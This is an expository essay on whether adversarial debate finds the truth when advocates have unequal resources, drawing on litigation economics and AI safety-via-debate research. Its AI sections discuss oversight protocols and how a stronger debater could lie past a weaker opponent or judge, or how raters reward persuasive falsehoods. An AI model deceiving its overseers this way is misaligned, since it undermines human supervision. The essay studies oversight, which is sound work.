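# Does adversarial debate reach the truth when the debaters have unequal resources?

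## Adversarial procedures, AI debate and the kinds of inequality between advocates

An adversarial procedure settles a disputed question by having two parties with opposed interests argue before a neutral judge, jury or arbitrator. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries work this way. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a similar arrangement, which they call debate, as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Both practices rest on the hope that the advocate defending the correct answer will win more often than the opponent. But advocates seldom have equal means. One may have more money, a better lawyer, private knowledge of the facts or, among AI systems, more computing power, and it is unclear how often the correct side still wins under these conditions.

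### The adversarial idea and its inquisitorial rival

The case for letting partisans run an inquiry rests mostly on incentives. Each party wants to win, so each has a reason to look hard for favourable evidence and for weak points in the other side's story. The judge has no case to build and can listen to both before deciding. Mirjan Damaška, a scholar of comparative law, sets out this argument in the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*. Defenders of the system believe that a judge who gathers all the proof alone cannot truly keep an open mind and lacks sufficient incentive to do the job well.

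In inquisitorial procedure, the tradition of continental Europe, an official with no stake in the outcome collects the evidence, questions the witnesses and compiles a single case file. Damaška calls this an official inquiry and the adversarial trial a regulated contest. In adversarial procedure, the two parties prepare independent cases before the trial, so an imbalance between them can do damage long before a judge sees any evidence. Pretrial detention, for instance, makes it harder for defendants to prepare their case, and prosecutors usually have far greater resources and legal powers of investigation than the defence.

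Actual legal systems mix the two. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, an economic model of how much effort litigants put into winning, represents the choice between them as a continuous scale. The distinction is still useful because it identifies who supplies the evidence. When the parties supply it, the judge's information depends on what each could afford to find. An underfunded investigating judge also finds less, but nothing in the design makes the missing evidence favour the richer party.

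Lawyers from other traditions have long doubted that a clash of zealous partisans is the best way to find the truth. They add, in Damaška's account, that the American defendant's many chances of escaping conviction exist mainly for people who can hire high-powered counsel. Some defenders of the adversarial trial accept that the competition can fail but disagree about how to fix it. One camp wants the judge to intervene to restore the balance, much as governments correct market failures. Another fears that an active judge would weaken the advocates' incentive to work, and would rather replace an ineffective advocate with a more capable one. Both camps assume that a contest between unequal advocates is less trustworthy than one between equals. That is plausible but not obvious, since a rich advocate who is also right presumably helps the judge.

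### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that training a model by having people judge its behaviour fails once a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. They proposed having a second AI system look for the flaw and letting a person judge the argument that follows.

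In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximises its own probability of winning. Both debaters can be copies of one model that learns by self-play, competing against itself and adjusting to who wins. The debate is needed only for training, and afterwards the model can state its answer without one.

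Their running example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska. The other says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might have thought the matter settled, until a debater produced a fact the judge had not considered. The example also shows how inequality could change the outcome. If the second debater had lacked the means to look up passport services, the exchange would have ended one step earlier and Alaska would have won.

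AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A debate about a picture the judge cannot see shows why this might be true. The picture shows a cat, but one debater insists it is a dog. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too, and the liar has to invent something else. A false answer has to fit every fact an opponent might raise, so the opponent needs only one that does not fit. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A theorem about optimal play gives the idea some support,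 but they treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the proposal, likens the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Unlike lawyers, who argue for whichever side hires them, debaters in the original game choose their answers and may even choose the same one, so nobody is rewarded for defending an assigned falsehood. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, which brings them closer to a courtroom. Irving and colleagues did the same in their first tests, and they wrote that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would inform the design of AI debates. Debate has since been used to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a strong model that learns from the verdicts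 of a weaker AI judge, which stays fixed.

A judge's accuracy after hearing debates means little without a baseline. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual one, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones reward answers that merely sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in ordinary use, when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

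Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a likely weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer so often. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead use open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it defends. The version with assigned answers is more interesting for the study of inequality, though, because it amounts to a debate in which one side has no resources.

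### Accuracy is not the same as an even score

Accuracy is the probability that the verdict matches the truth. Suppose that A and B are equally able and argue 100 cases, that A is right in 50 of them and B in the other 50, and that whoever is right wins with probability *p*. The expected verdicts are then:

| | Verdict for A | Verdict for B |
|---|---|---|
| A is right (50 cases) | 50*p*, correct | 50(1 − *p*), wrong |
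| B is right (50 cases) | 50(1 − *p*), wrong | 50*p*, correct |

Accuracy is *p*, but the column of verdicts for A adds up to 50 whatever *p* is. A judge who always finds the truth, one who tosses a coin and one who is always fooled all produce the same even score. A 50% win rate for each side therefore shows that the two are evenly matched, but not whether the verdicts are right.

Now let the two differ in strength. Write *p*<sub>A</sub> for A's chance of winning when A is right, and *p*<sub>B</sub> for B's chance when B is right. With the cases still split evenly:

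- A's win rate = ½ + (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/2
- accuracy = (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>)/2

A's win rate depends on the difference between each side's chance of winning when it is right, and accuracy depends on the average of those two chances, so either can change without the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each side is right in half the cases and has an 80% chance of winning when it is right. If A then becomes richer, the chances might change to 95% for A and 55% for B. A would then win 70% of all cases, and accuracy would fall to 75%. If the chances instead changed to 95% and 75%, A would win 60% of cases and accuracy would rise to 85%. Extra resources on one side reduce accuracy only when they make more correct verdicts wrong than wrong verdicts correct.

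Courts complicate the calculation because nobody assigns the true side at random. Suppose A is right in 70 cases out of 100, and the right side wins 95% of the time when it is A and 55% when it is B. Accuracy is then 83%, higher than it was between equals. But high accuracy can make a procedure look better than it is, because a procedure tracks the truth only to the extent that its verdicts would change if the facts did. A judge who always sided with A would give the same verdict whatever the facts were, yet would be correct in 70 cases out of 100.

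AI researchers measure a debater's win rate separately from the judge's accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of the answers because some answers are easier to defend. They define accuracy as the share of questions the judge answers correctly when a model debates a copy of itself. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition of accuracy. Accuracy measured this way comes from debates between equals, so by itself it does not predict what would happen if one copy had ten times the computing power of the other.

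### Five ways for advocates to be unequal

"Resources" covers several things that behave differently. The most familiar is budget, the total money or working time an advocate can put into a case. An injured worker and the corporation they are suing seldom have equal budgets.

Two advocates with equal budgets may still need different amounts of effort to gather the same amount of evidence. A prosecutor with legal powers of investigation can easily obtain what a defence lawyer must spend weeks pursuing, and a defendant in detention must work harder for almost everything. The facts also affect the effort required, since an advocate searching for a receipt that exists will usually find support sooner than one searching for traces of a payment that nobody made.

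Skill is how well an advocate can use the evidence they already have. Khan and colleagues measure it in AI debaters with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater rated *E*<sub>1</sub> beats one rated *E*<sub>2</sub> with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The rating measures how often a debater persuades the judge, and it can be computed without knowing which answers are true.

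Advocates can have unequal information before either side spends any money. A company knows what is in its own files, and a defendant knows where he was on the night of the crime. A larger budget may not close this gap, because the other side may have no duty to share what it knows. Damaška quotes a maxim from the continental procedures most dominated by the parties: "Nobody is expected to supply weapons to his adversary."

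Compute, the amount of computing power a debater uses, has no close courtroom equivalent. It can go into training a larger model, reasoning longer in private before each statement, or writing more drafts. In the simplest case, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. If one copy of a model submits its first draft and another submits the best of sixteen, the two differ only in compute. Such a difference is hard to isolate among people because richer clients can hire better lawyers, so a study that compares rich and poor litigants may be measuring the effects of both money and legal skill.

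Inequality in budget, effort or compute can be measured by the resource ratio, which is the false side's resources divided by the true side's. At a ratio of 1 the sides are equal, and above 1 the false side has the advantage. In consultancy, the ratio is zero when the lone consultant is right and infinite when the consultant is wrong. Inequality in skill or information needs separate measures.

### The gap between debaters and the gap to the judge

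Most AI experiments study a different inequality, the gap between the debaters and the judge. They test whether a weak judge can supervise strong debaters, so they vary that gap while keeping the debaters equal to each other.

The early experiments gave debaters an advantage over the judge by hiding information from the judge. Irving and colleagues could not yet build debaters that reasoned better than a person, so in *AI safety via debate* they instead gave the debaters a source that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues let both debaters read a whole short story, while the judge saw only the arguments and brief quotations, on average at most 1.8% of the story per round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses a story that only the debaters can read in full.

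Kenton and colleagues objected that future AI systems will surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to facts. They added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and they tried judges of several strengths. In their main experiments the same model, Gemini Pro 1.5, argued both sides. Elasky and colleagues likewise used one model to propose and criticise answers before a weaker judge. In one pairing the debating model could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles unaided and the judge 12.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a single debater throughout, so only the judges vary in capability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes much of the experimental work as symmetric, with debaters who differ only in who speaks first. There are exceptions,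 including a tournament in which Khan and colleagues matched different debaters against each other.

Results about weak judges do not carry over to unequal debaters. A judge who knows little needs help from both sides, and equal debaters can both provide it. When one debater is much weaker, most of the help comes from the other, and the judge may be unable to tell whether an argument went unanswered because it was sound or because the opponent lacked the resources to answer it. A judge who knows less is also less able to make up for the missing reply.

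*AI safety via debate* avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters are "approximately matched in strength", because a debater who is too strong may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Self-play seems to guarantee the match, since both debaters run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The only imbalance that Irving and colleagues discuss at length is the advantage of speaking first or second. To correct it, they suggest simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or a points handicap like the one in Go.

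Beth Barnes, who ran trial debates with human participants at OpenAI, put the same condition more cautiously in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Barnes hopes that people slightly favour the truth when the debaters are evenly matched, and a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing debater raised the relevant criticisms. Identical weights help ensure this because they equalise skill, and a designer can also give both copies the same documents and compute. These measures do not ensure that the true answer is as easy to defend as the false one. The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, applies to debaters of equal strength and does not specify how much stronger a liar must be before lying becomes the easier task.

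## How spending turns into verdicts, and how much each side chooses to spend

How much the false side must outspend the true side depends on how much the facts help the advocate who is right and how much extra spending helps the advocate who can afford it. Economists who study litigation combine both effects in a formula from the theory of contests, which Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying and other rent-seeking, or efforts to capture existing wealth. A lawsuit over a fixed sum has the same structure because both sides pay to compete and one takes the prize.

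### From spending to a probability of winning

Suppose that the true side spends *x* on its case and the false side spends *y*. In the contest formula, the true side wins with probability

*t*·*x*<sup>*r*</sup> / (*t*·*x*<sup>*r*</sup> + *y*<sup>*r*</sup>)

The odds in favour of the true side are *t* × (*x*/*y*)<sup>*r*</sup>, where *t* is the truth advantage and *r* is decisiveness. If both sides spend the same amount, the odds are *t* to 1, so a truth advantage of 3 gives the true side a 75% chance of winning. An advocate who triples their spending multiplies their odds by about 1.7 when *r* = 0.5, by three when *r* = 1, and by nine when *r* = 2.

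Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* shows how a judge's way of deciding could produce a formula of this kind. Each side's spending produces arguments, with diminishing returns. The facts and the law give one side a head start equivalent to *M* arguments. Unpredictable influences, such as the judge's attitudes, add a random amount, and the judge finds for whichever side then seems to have the stronger case. If the number of arguments grows with the logarithm of spending, and the random amount follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the chance of winning is exactly the contest formula. The truth advantage *t* is *e*<sup>*M*</sup>, so *t* = 3 corresponds to a head start of about 1.1 arguments.

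With no head start and *r* = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* uses this version for the part of a case that rests on the parties' own evidence. A party that does 60% of the spending can expect to win 60% of that part, whoever is right, and the merits affect the outcome through the judge's independent investigation. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, instead include the defendant's true fault in the function. They count an outcome as just when the plaintiff's degree of success matches the defendant's degree of fault, and they find that justice in this sense depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

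### The break-even resource ratio

If *R* is the resource ratio *y*/*x*, the odds for the true side are *t*/*R*<sup>*r*</sup>. The odds are even when *R* = *t*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, the break-even ratio. The true side is more likely to win below this ratio, and the false side is more likely to win above it.

With a truth advantage of 3, the formula gives these chances of a correct verdict:

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
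|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False side spends three times as much | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| True side spends three times as much | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Average of the two unequal cases | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Break-even resource ratio | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |

The same truth advantage can thus offset a ninefold spending disadvantage in one court and less than a twofold disadvantage in another. Both numbers are needed to tell whether a procedure is safe against unequal spending, but verdicts between sides that spend equally show only *t*.

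When the richer advocate is as likely to be right as wrong, inequality always lowers average accuracy under the contest formula, as the row of averages illustrates. At *r* = 1, tripling one side's spending triples the odds of a correct verdict if that side is right and divides them by three if it is wrong. Odds of 3 to 1 become either 9 to 1, which adds 15 percentage points to accuracy, or 1 to 1, which takes away 25. The loss is larger than the gain because the true side starts as the favourite. As the gap in spending grows without limit, the richer side wins almost every case and average accuracy falls towards 50%.

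If the judge in Katz's model becomes more erratic, so that the spread of the random influences doubles, *r* and the logarithm of *t* both halve. If *r* was 1 and *t* was 3, they become 0.5 and 1.7. Accuracy when both sides spend the same drops from 75% to 63%. The break-even ratio is still 3, because it is the point at which the false side's extra spending buys as many additional arguments as the true side gets for free, and randomness in the judging doesn't change the number of arguments. It only improves the chances of whichever side is behind. Above the break-even ratio this is the true side, so an erratic judge would be right slightly more often than a steady one.

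### What the parties choose to spend

So far the amounts have been fixed, but litigants usually choose how much to spend, and their choice depends on what they stand to win. Let *x* and *y* now measure work, such as hours of a lawyer's time. A unit of work costs the true side *c*<sub>x</sub> and the false side *c*<sub>y</sub>, and winning is worth *V*<sub>x</sub> to the true side and *V*<sub>y</sub> to the false side. Each side pays its own costs and wants to maximise its expected gain.

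If *p* is the true side's chance of winning, a little more work raises that chance at the rate *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)/*x*. The true side keeps adding work until the value of this improvement no longer exceeds its cost, and the false side does the same. In equilibrium this means:

- *c*<sub>x</sub>·*x* = *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)·*V*<sub>x</sub>
- *c*<sub>y</sub>·*y* = *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)·*V*<sub>y</sub>

Dividing one equation by the other gives

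*x*/*y* = (*V*<sub>x</sub>/*c*<sub>x</sub>) / (*V*<sub>y</sub>/*c*<sub>y</sub>)

Two sides with equal stakes and equal costs do the same amount of work as each other, however strong or weak their cases are. When one side's probability of winning rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so the merits affect both incentives equally. Accuracy is then *t*/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the truth advantage, or 75% when *t* = 3.

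The merits do affect how much the two sides spend in total. With *r* = 1 and equal stakes, each side spends a quarter of the stake when the truth gives no advantage (*t* = 1). Their total is then half the stake, the figure *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* gives for a purely adversarial system. The total falls to 37.5% of the stake at *t* = 3 and to 18% at *t* = 9. Close cases attract more spending because an additional argument is more likely to decide them.

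A long dispute was partly about whether so much private effort is worth its cost. Tullock defended inquisitorial procedure, while Richard Posner preferred to let a case be run by the parties who bear its costs and receive its benefits. In the model of *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, giving more weight to the judge's own findings reduces both parties' spending and makes the outcome depend less on who spent more.

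The equilibrium implies that wealth alone gives no advantage. A billionaire and a shopkeeper disputing the same $10,000 would spend the same amount if their lawyers charged the same and both could pay. One side gains an advantage when winning matters more to it, when it pays less for the same work, or when its opponent can't afford to spend as much as would be worthwhile. Katz argues on this basis that organisations which litigate often have a systematic advantage over people who go to court once.

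Contingency fees, a common way of paying lawyers, have a similar effect. The plaintiff's lawyer receives a share of any award and nothing if the case fails. Callister, Granato and Pang, in *Expert Asymmetry*, model what happens when this lawyer must also pay for expert witnesses in advance. Their data on a decade of securities class actions, which prompted the question, show that defendants spend systematically more on experts. The contest formula shows why. If the lawyer keeps a third of the award but pays the whole cost of an expert, the lawyer has a third as much at stake as the defendant and so spends a third as much. With *t* = 3 and *r* = 1, plaintiffs who are right would win 50% of their cases and defendants who are right would win 90%.

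Each side's spending also affects how much the other finds worth spending. When the favourite spends more, the case becomes less close and the underdog cuts back, whereas extra spending by the underdog makes the case closer and leads the favourite to spend more too. Katz shows that at equilibrium exactly one party's spending provokes the other to spend more, although lawyers often say that all spending does.

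Suppose *t* = 3, *r* = 1 and the stakes are equal. If the true side's unit cost doubles, it does 36% less work, the false side does 28% more, and accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. If the false side's unit cost doubles instead, both sides do less work and accuracy rises to 86%. In Katz's model, an advocate whose unit cost rises always becomes less likely to win, though the rival's reaction can weaken or strengthen the effect.

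### When no such equilibrium exists

The equations above describe an equilibrium only if neither side would do better by spending nothing. Substituting the false side's costs into its expected gain gives (1 − *p*)(1 − *rp*)·*V*<sub>y</sub>, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/*r*. Likewise, the true side's expected gain is negative once 1 − *p* exceeds 1/*r*. Both sides therefore spend in equilibrium only if neither side's chance of winning exceeds 1/*r*.

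This always holds when *r* is 1 or less. If the true side has a 75% chance of winning, it holds for *r* up to 4/3. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2015), in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation*, derive an equivalent condition for equal stakes. The table's 75% for equal spending at *r* = 2 can therefore describe two advocates with fixed budgets, but not two who choose how much to spend.

For higher values of decisiveness, Carbonara and colleagues assume that the party still willing to fight moves first and commits to spending just enough to make the other give up. With *t* = 3 and equal stakes, this party is the true side for any decisiveness between 4/3 and 4. Greater decisiveness helps the truth in that range because the false side never contests the case. Above 4, either side could drive the other out, so whichever commits first wins. These results depend heavily on who is assumed to move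 first, but they show that a procedure very sensitive to spending may lead more parties to give up without a contest.

### Loser-pays rules

In the United States each party normally pays its own lawyers. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's legal costs. A party then bears the cost of its own lawyers only if it loses, so extra legal work has a lower expected cost for the favourite, who will probably get the money back. The rule also makes losing more expensive. Gong and McAfee, in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, find that lawyers always benefit from the rule because the higher stakes lead clients to use them more.

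With equal stakes and unit costs, each side's share of total spending under the English rule equals its chance of winning. Combining this with the contest formula gives *x*/*y* = *t*<sup>1/(1 − *r*)</sup>, a ratio that Carbonara and colleagues also derive. Unlike the American rule, the English rule makes effort depend on the merits. For *t* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, the true side spends nine times as much as the false side and wins 90% of the time, compared with 75% when each side pays its own costs. Total spending also rises from 19% of the stake to 100%. At a decisiveness of 1 or more there is no equilibrium, because every increase in spending raises the stakes enough to justify another.

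Loser-pays rules favour whichever side is already ahead, whether or not it is right. When the two sides have different unit costs, the odds under the English rule (the loser pays) equal the odds under the American rule (each side pays its own costs) raised to the power 1/(1 − *r*). For *r* = 0.5, that means squaring them. Suppose the false side can do the same work for a sixteenth of the cost. The true side's odds would be 3 to 4 under the American rule and 9 to 16 under the English rule, so accuracy would fall from 43% to 36%. The cost disadvantage at which the true side stops being the favourite is the same under both rules.

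The rule also changes who goes to court. In the example with equal costs, the false side would win only 10% of the time and pay all the costs whenever it lost. On average, it would end up worse off by 80% of the stake than if it had not contested the case, so it would presumably drop the claim or pay what it owed. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff with a true claim but much higher costs than the defendant might never sue.

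Many fee-shifting rules limit how much the winner can recover, and Carbonara and colleagues find that these limits matter a great deal. If both sides spend more than the recoverable amount, each pays for its last hour of work whatever the verdict, as under the American rule. They therefore spend equally again, though both spend more because the stakes are higher. With *t* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, spending stays equal and accuracy stays at 75% until the limit reaches one sixth of the stake. Beyond that point, the false side expects to lose money by going to trial. Carbonara and colleagues conclude that limited fee shifting can reduce the number of lawsuits, and possibly the expected spending, while sorting out the cases worth bringing. This sorting favours true claims only if the side with the true claim is also the favourite.

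### Spending caps

In the contest formula, a spending cap that binds two equal parties equally saves them money but does not affect accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of their spending.

A spending cap can do more when the parties are unequal. Suppose *t* = 3, *r* = 1, and the richer side values winning three times as much as the poorer side does. Without a cap, the richer side does three times as much work, and accuracy is 50% when it is wrong and 90% when it is right. Capping each side's spending at a quarter of what the case is worth to the poorer side raises accuracy to 71% when the richer side is wrong and lowers it only to 87% when the richer side is right. If each side is right half the time, average accuracy rises from 70% to 79%.

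That calculation assumes the cap covers everything that influences the judge. A client who can no longer buy more hours may still buy a better lawyer at the same hourly rate, or draw on work done for an earlier case. Katz notes that a party with a lawyer already on retainer can more easily commit to high spending, and a cap on the fees of a single trial might not reduce this advantage.

### When spending gives the judge information

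Because only the ratio matters, the contest formula predicts that a trial is as accurate when each side spends an hour as when each spends a year. This is implausible for any procedure meant to uncover facts. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models a political campaign in which spending produces information that voters can use, and the same model can describe a trial.

*The War of Information* (Pesendorfer 2006, an early draft) models how spending leads to a verdict. Two advocates begin with equal chances of being right. As long as one of them pays, everyone sees a stream of unbiased but noisy evidence about which side is right, and the judge's belief shifts with it. Only the advocate who is behind pays, hoping to catch up, since the other would win if the case stopped there. The trial ends when the advocate who is behind gives up.

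Each advocate therefore needs to decide only how bad things must look before quitting. Let *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> measure their persistence on a scale from 0 to 1. An advocate with persistence *a* quits when the judge puts the chance that they are right at (1 − *a*)/2. With persistence of 0.6, for example, an advocate gives up when that chance has fallen to 20%. The first advocate wins with probability *a*<sub>1</sub>/(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>), and accuracy is

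½ + *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>/(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>)

If both advocates have a persistence of 0.6, accuracy is 80%. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.3, accuracy is 72.5%. The more persistent advocate then wins 75% of cases, but only 65% of those verdicts are correct, because the opponent gave up while there was still little evidence. When the less persistent advocate wins, the verdict is correct 95% of the time. A very rich advocate cannot make up for a rival who quits early, because the rich advocate pays for evidence only while behind, and the trial ends as soon as the rival is behind and stops paying.

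Raising one advocate's costs makes that advocate less persistent and the rival more persistent. In Katz's contest, by contrast, a favourite makes less effort when an underdog's costs rise. Persistence on one side is worth more to the judge when the other side is persistent too. Making the advantaged advocate's evidence more expensive can therefore improve accuracy, even though it discourages that advocate from providing true and useful information. Pesendorfer finds that this works only if the gap between the two advocates' costs is large enough. When their costs are similar, raising either one's costs makes the judge worse off, and raising the disadvantaged advocate's costs makes the judge worse off whatever the gap. A uniform tax on both can help if the gap is very large. Limits on campaign donations could have the same effect, since they most hinder the candidate with wealthy supporters.

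Raising the stronger advocate's costs may improve accuracy only slightly. In the example with persistence of 0.9 and 0.3, it helps far less than lowering the weaker advocate's costs, which the draft's formulas imply are about nine times the stronger one's. Doubling the stronger advocate's costs changes the persistence values to 0.81 and 0.32 and raises accuracy from 72.5% to 73%. Halving the weaker advocate's costs instead changes them to 0.88 and 0.49 and raises accuracy to 81%.

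The draft also considers a defendant who knows whether he is liable, facing a plaintiff who does not. In one equilibrium, a defendant who is not liable never gives up, whatever the evidence seems to show, while a liable one sometimes does. Continuing to fight is therefore evidence that the defendant is not liable. A defendant who is not liable always wins, and his costs don't affect accuracy, although the plaintiff's costs still affect how often a liable defendant escapes liability. This is an exception to the rule that a party's lack of money makes verdicts less accurate, but it requires a defendant who can always afford to continue, so it would not hold if he had a fixed budget.

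### Why pay advocates by the verdict

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason for informing a judge by paying two advocates to win, rather than hiring a single investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Their reason does not depend on bias or on the value of debate. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend their model.

A decision maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. Someone who investigates one of these possible reasons at cost *K* finds hard evidence for it with probability *q*. Evidence for only one policy justifies that policy. If evidence turns up for both or neither, the status quo is best. The decision maker's contract can link pay only to the decision, because no court could verify effort or evidence.

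A lone investigator then has a weak incentive to investigate both causes. Two conflicting findings cancel out and leave the status quo in place, as if the investigator had done nothing, so paying for that outcome would reward idleness. But if the investigator is paid for a change, they are discouraged from looking for evidence that might prevent it.

Suppose *q* = 0.4. An investigator who examines one cause has a 40% chance of bringing about a change, and one who examines both has a 48% chance. The second investigation costs *K*, the same as the first, but adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of a reward. The reward for a change must therefore be 12.5*K* to make the second investigation worthwhile, so the decision maker pays 6*K* on average for work that costs 2*K*. If *q* is one half or more, no reward is large enough to make an investigator examine both causes.

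Two advocates, each paid only if their own policy wins, solve the problem. An advocate who investigates wins when they find evidence and the opponent does not, which happens 24% of the time, while one who does nothing never wins. A reward of about 4.2*K* is therefore enough to make investigating worthwhile, and the decision maker pays each advocate *K* on average, which is the cost of investigating.

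Beniers and colleagues show that this becomes harder when evidence arrives gradually. If the advocate for A finds something early, the advocate for B can at best restore the status quo. An advocate paid only for winning would then stop searching, so the decision maker must also pay for a draw, and advocates can then earn more than their work costs. Letting one side search before the other reduces this problem, because the decision maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. However, searching in turn takes longer or leaves each side less time to search.

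The model is a strong argument for partisan advocates, but it assumes they are equal. The reward just covers the cost of searching, so an advocate with somewhat higher costs and the same reward would not search at all, and the opponent's evidence would go unanswered. Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. Without that assumption, paying advocates by verdict gives them a motive to mislead as well as to search.

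### Where the contest formula is likely to fail

The formula's most important simplification is that the judge does not adjust for spending. An argument counts the same whether it comes from one lawyer or a team of fifty. Real judges can often see the difference, and Katz acknowledges that a sophisticated judge might treat heavy spending as a sign of what a party privately knows about its case. A judge who expected more from the richer side and discounted its arguments accordingly would reduce the effective value of *r*.

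The formula is also unrealistic at the extremes. If the true side spends nothing and the false side spends anything, the true side is certain to lose, however large the truth advantage. In consultancy, the formula implies that the judge accepts every answer, right or wrong, so accuracy would be only 50%. A judge who knows something about the subject, or who can ask questions, should do better. The problem comes from assuming that an argument's strength grows with the logarithm of spending, which makes the first few hours of work infinitely valuable. Katz's general model does not need this assumption. The formula is probably more reliable for resource ratios of 2 or 3 than for 100.

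It may also understate the value of being right. The worked examples mostly assume that both sides need the same amount of work to produce an argument, but true claims are often easier to support. If the false side must do twice the work to produce equally good evidence, the true side benefits from both its head start and its lighter workload, and a truth advantage of 3 yields 86% accuracy at *r* = 1. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) studies a court that cannot tell who really owns a disputed asset and awards it to whichever party presents the better case, which corresponds to infinite decisiveness. In such a court, the truth can influence the verdict only by making a good case easier to build.

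It is hard to estimate *t* and *r* from court records alone. Katz points out that most disputes end before trial, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a fair sample, and that nobody can directly observe how close a case was. If the better-funded side tends to win, the reason may be a high *r*, or it may be that litigants with good cases spend more freely. An experimenter can separate these explanations by deciding which side is right and giving each side a fixed budget.

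## Unequal search for evidence and what a judge can infer from it

In the contest formula, an advocate buys legal work by the hour, and more work raises the chance of winning. Much of that work is searching for evidence. Lawyers interview witnesses, read files and consult experts, then show the judge whatever helps their client and keep quiet about the rest. How far unequal budgets distort the verdict depends on what evidence exists and whether the judge can infer what each side left out.

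### When competition brings out every fact

In the simplest case, two parties with opposed interests both know all the facts and can prove any of them at no cost. Any fact that would change the decision helps one of them, and that party reveals it. The judge therefore reaches the same decision as a fully informed one, without needing to suspect either party of selecting evidence. This is the best-known result in Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

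A sophisticated judge may not need competition between debaters to reach the truth. Suppose a seller can prove how good a product is, and the buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves unproved. Every seller whose product is better than the worst then has a reason to prove it. But the buyer must know what the seller could have proved. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition between sufficiently opposed parties can make up for a judge's lack of this knowledge and suspicion.

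Unequal resources undermine the argument because the poorer party may never discover the fact that would save its case, or may not be able to afford the expert who could prove it. If only the richer party knows that fact, a naive judge will not hear it. The facts lost this way all favour the poorer party.

### Costly evidence before a naive jury

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a trial in which evidence is costly to produce and the jury is prejudiced. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains their model as a series of coin flips. Each flip costs the same amount, heads favours the plaintiff, and the probability of heads, *p*, is the defendant's true degree of fault. The plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails. The jury mistakes the combined reports for a random sample and uses them with its prior beliefs to estimate *p*.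 Froeb and Kobayashi find that the jury still reaches the right answer, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

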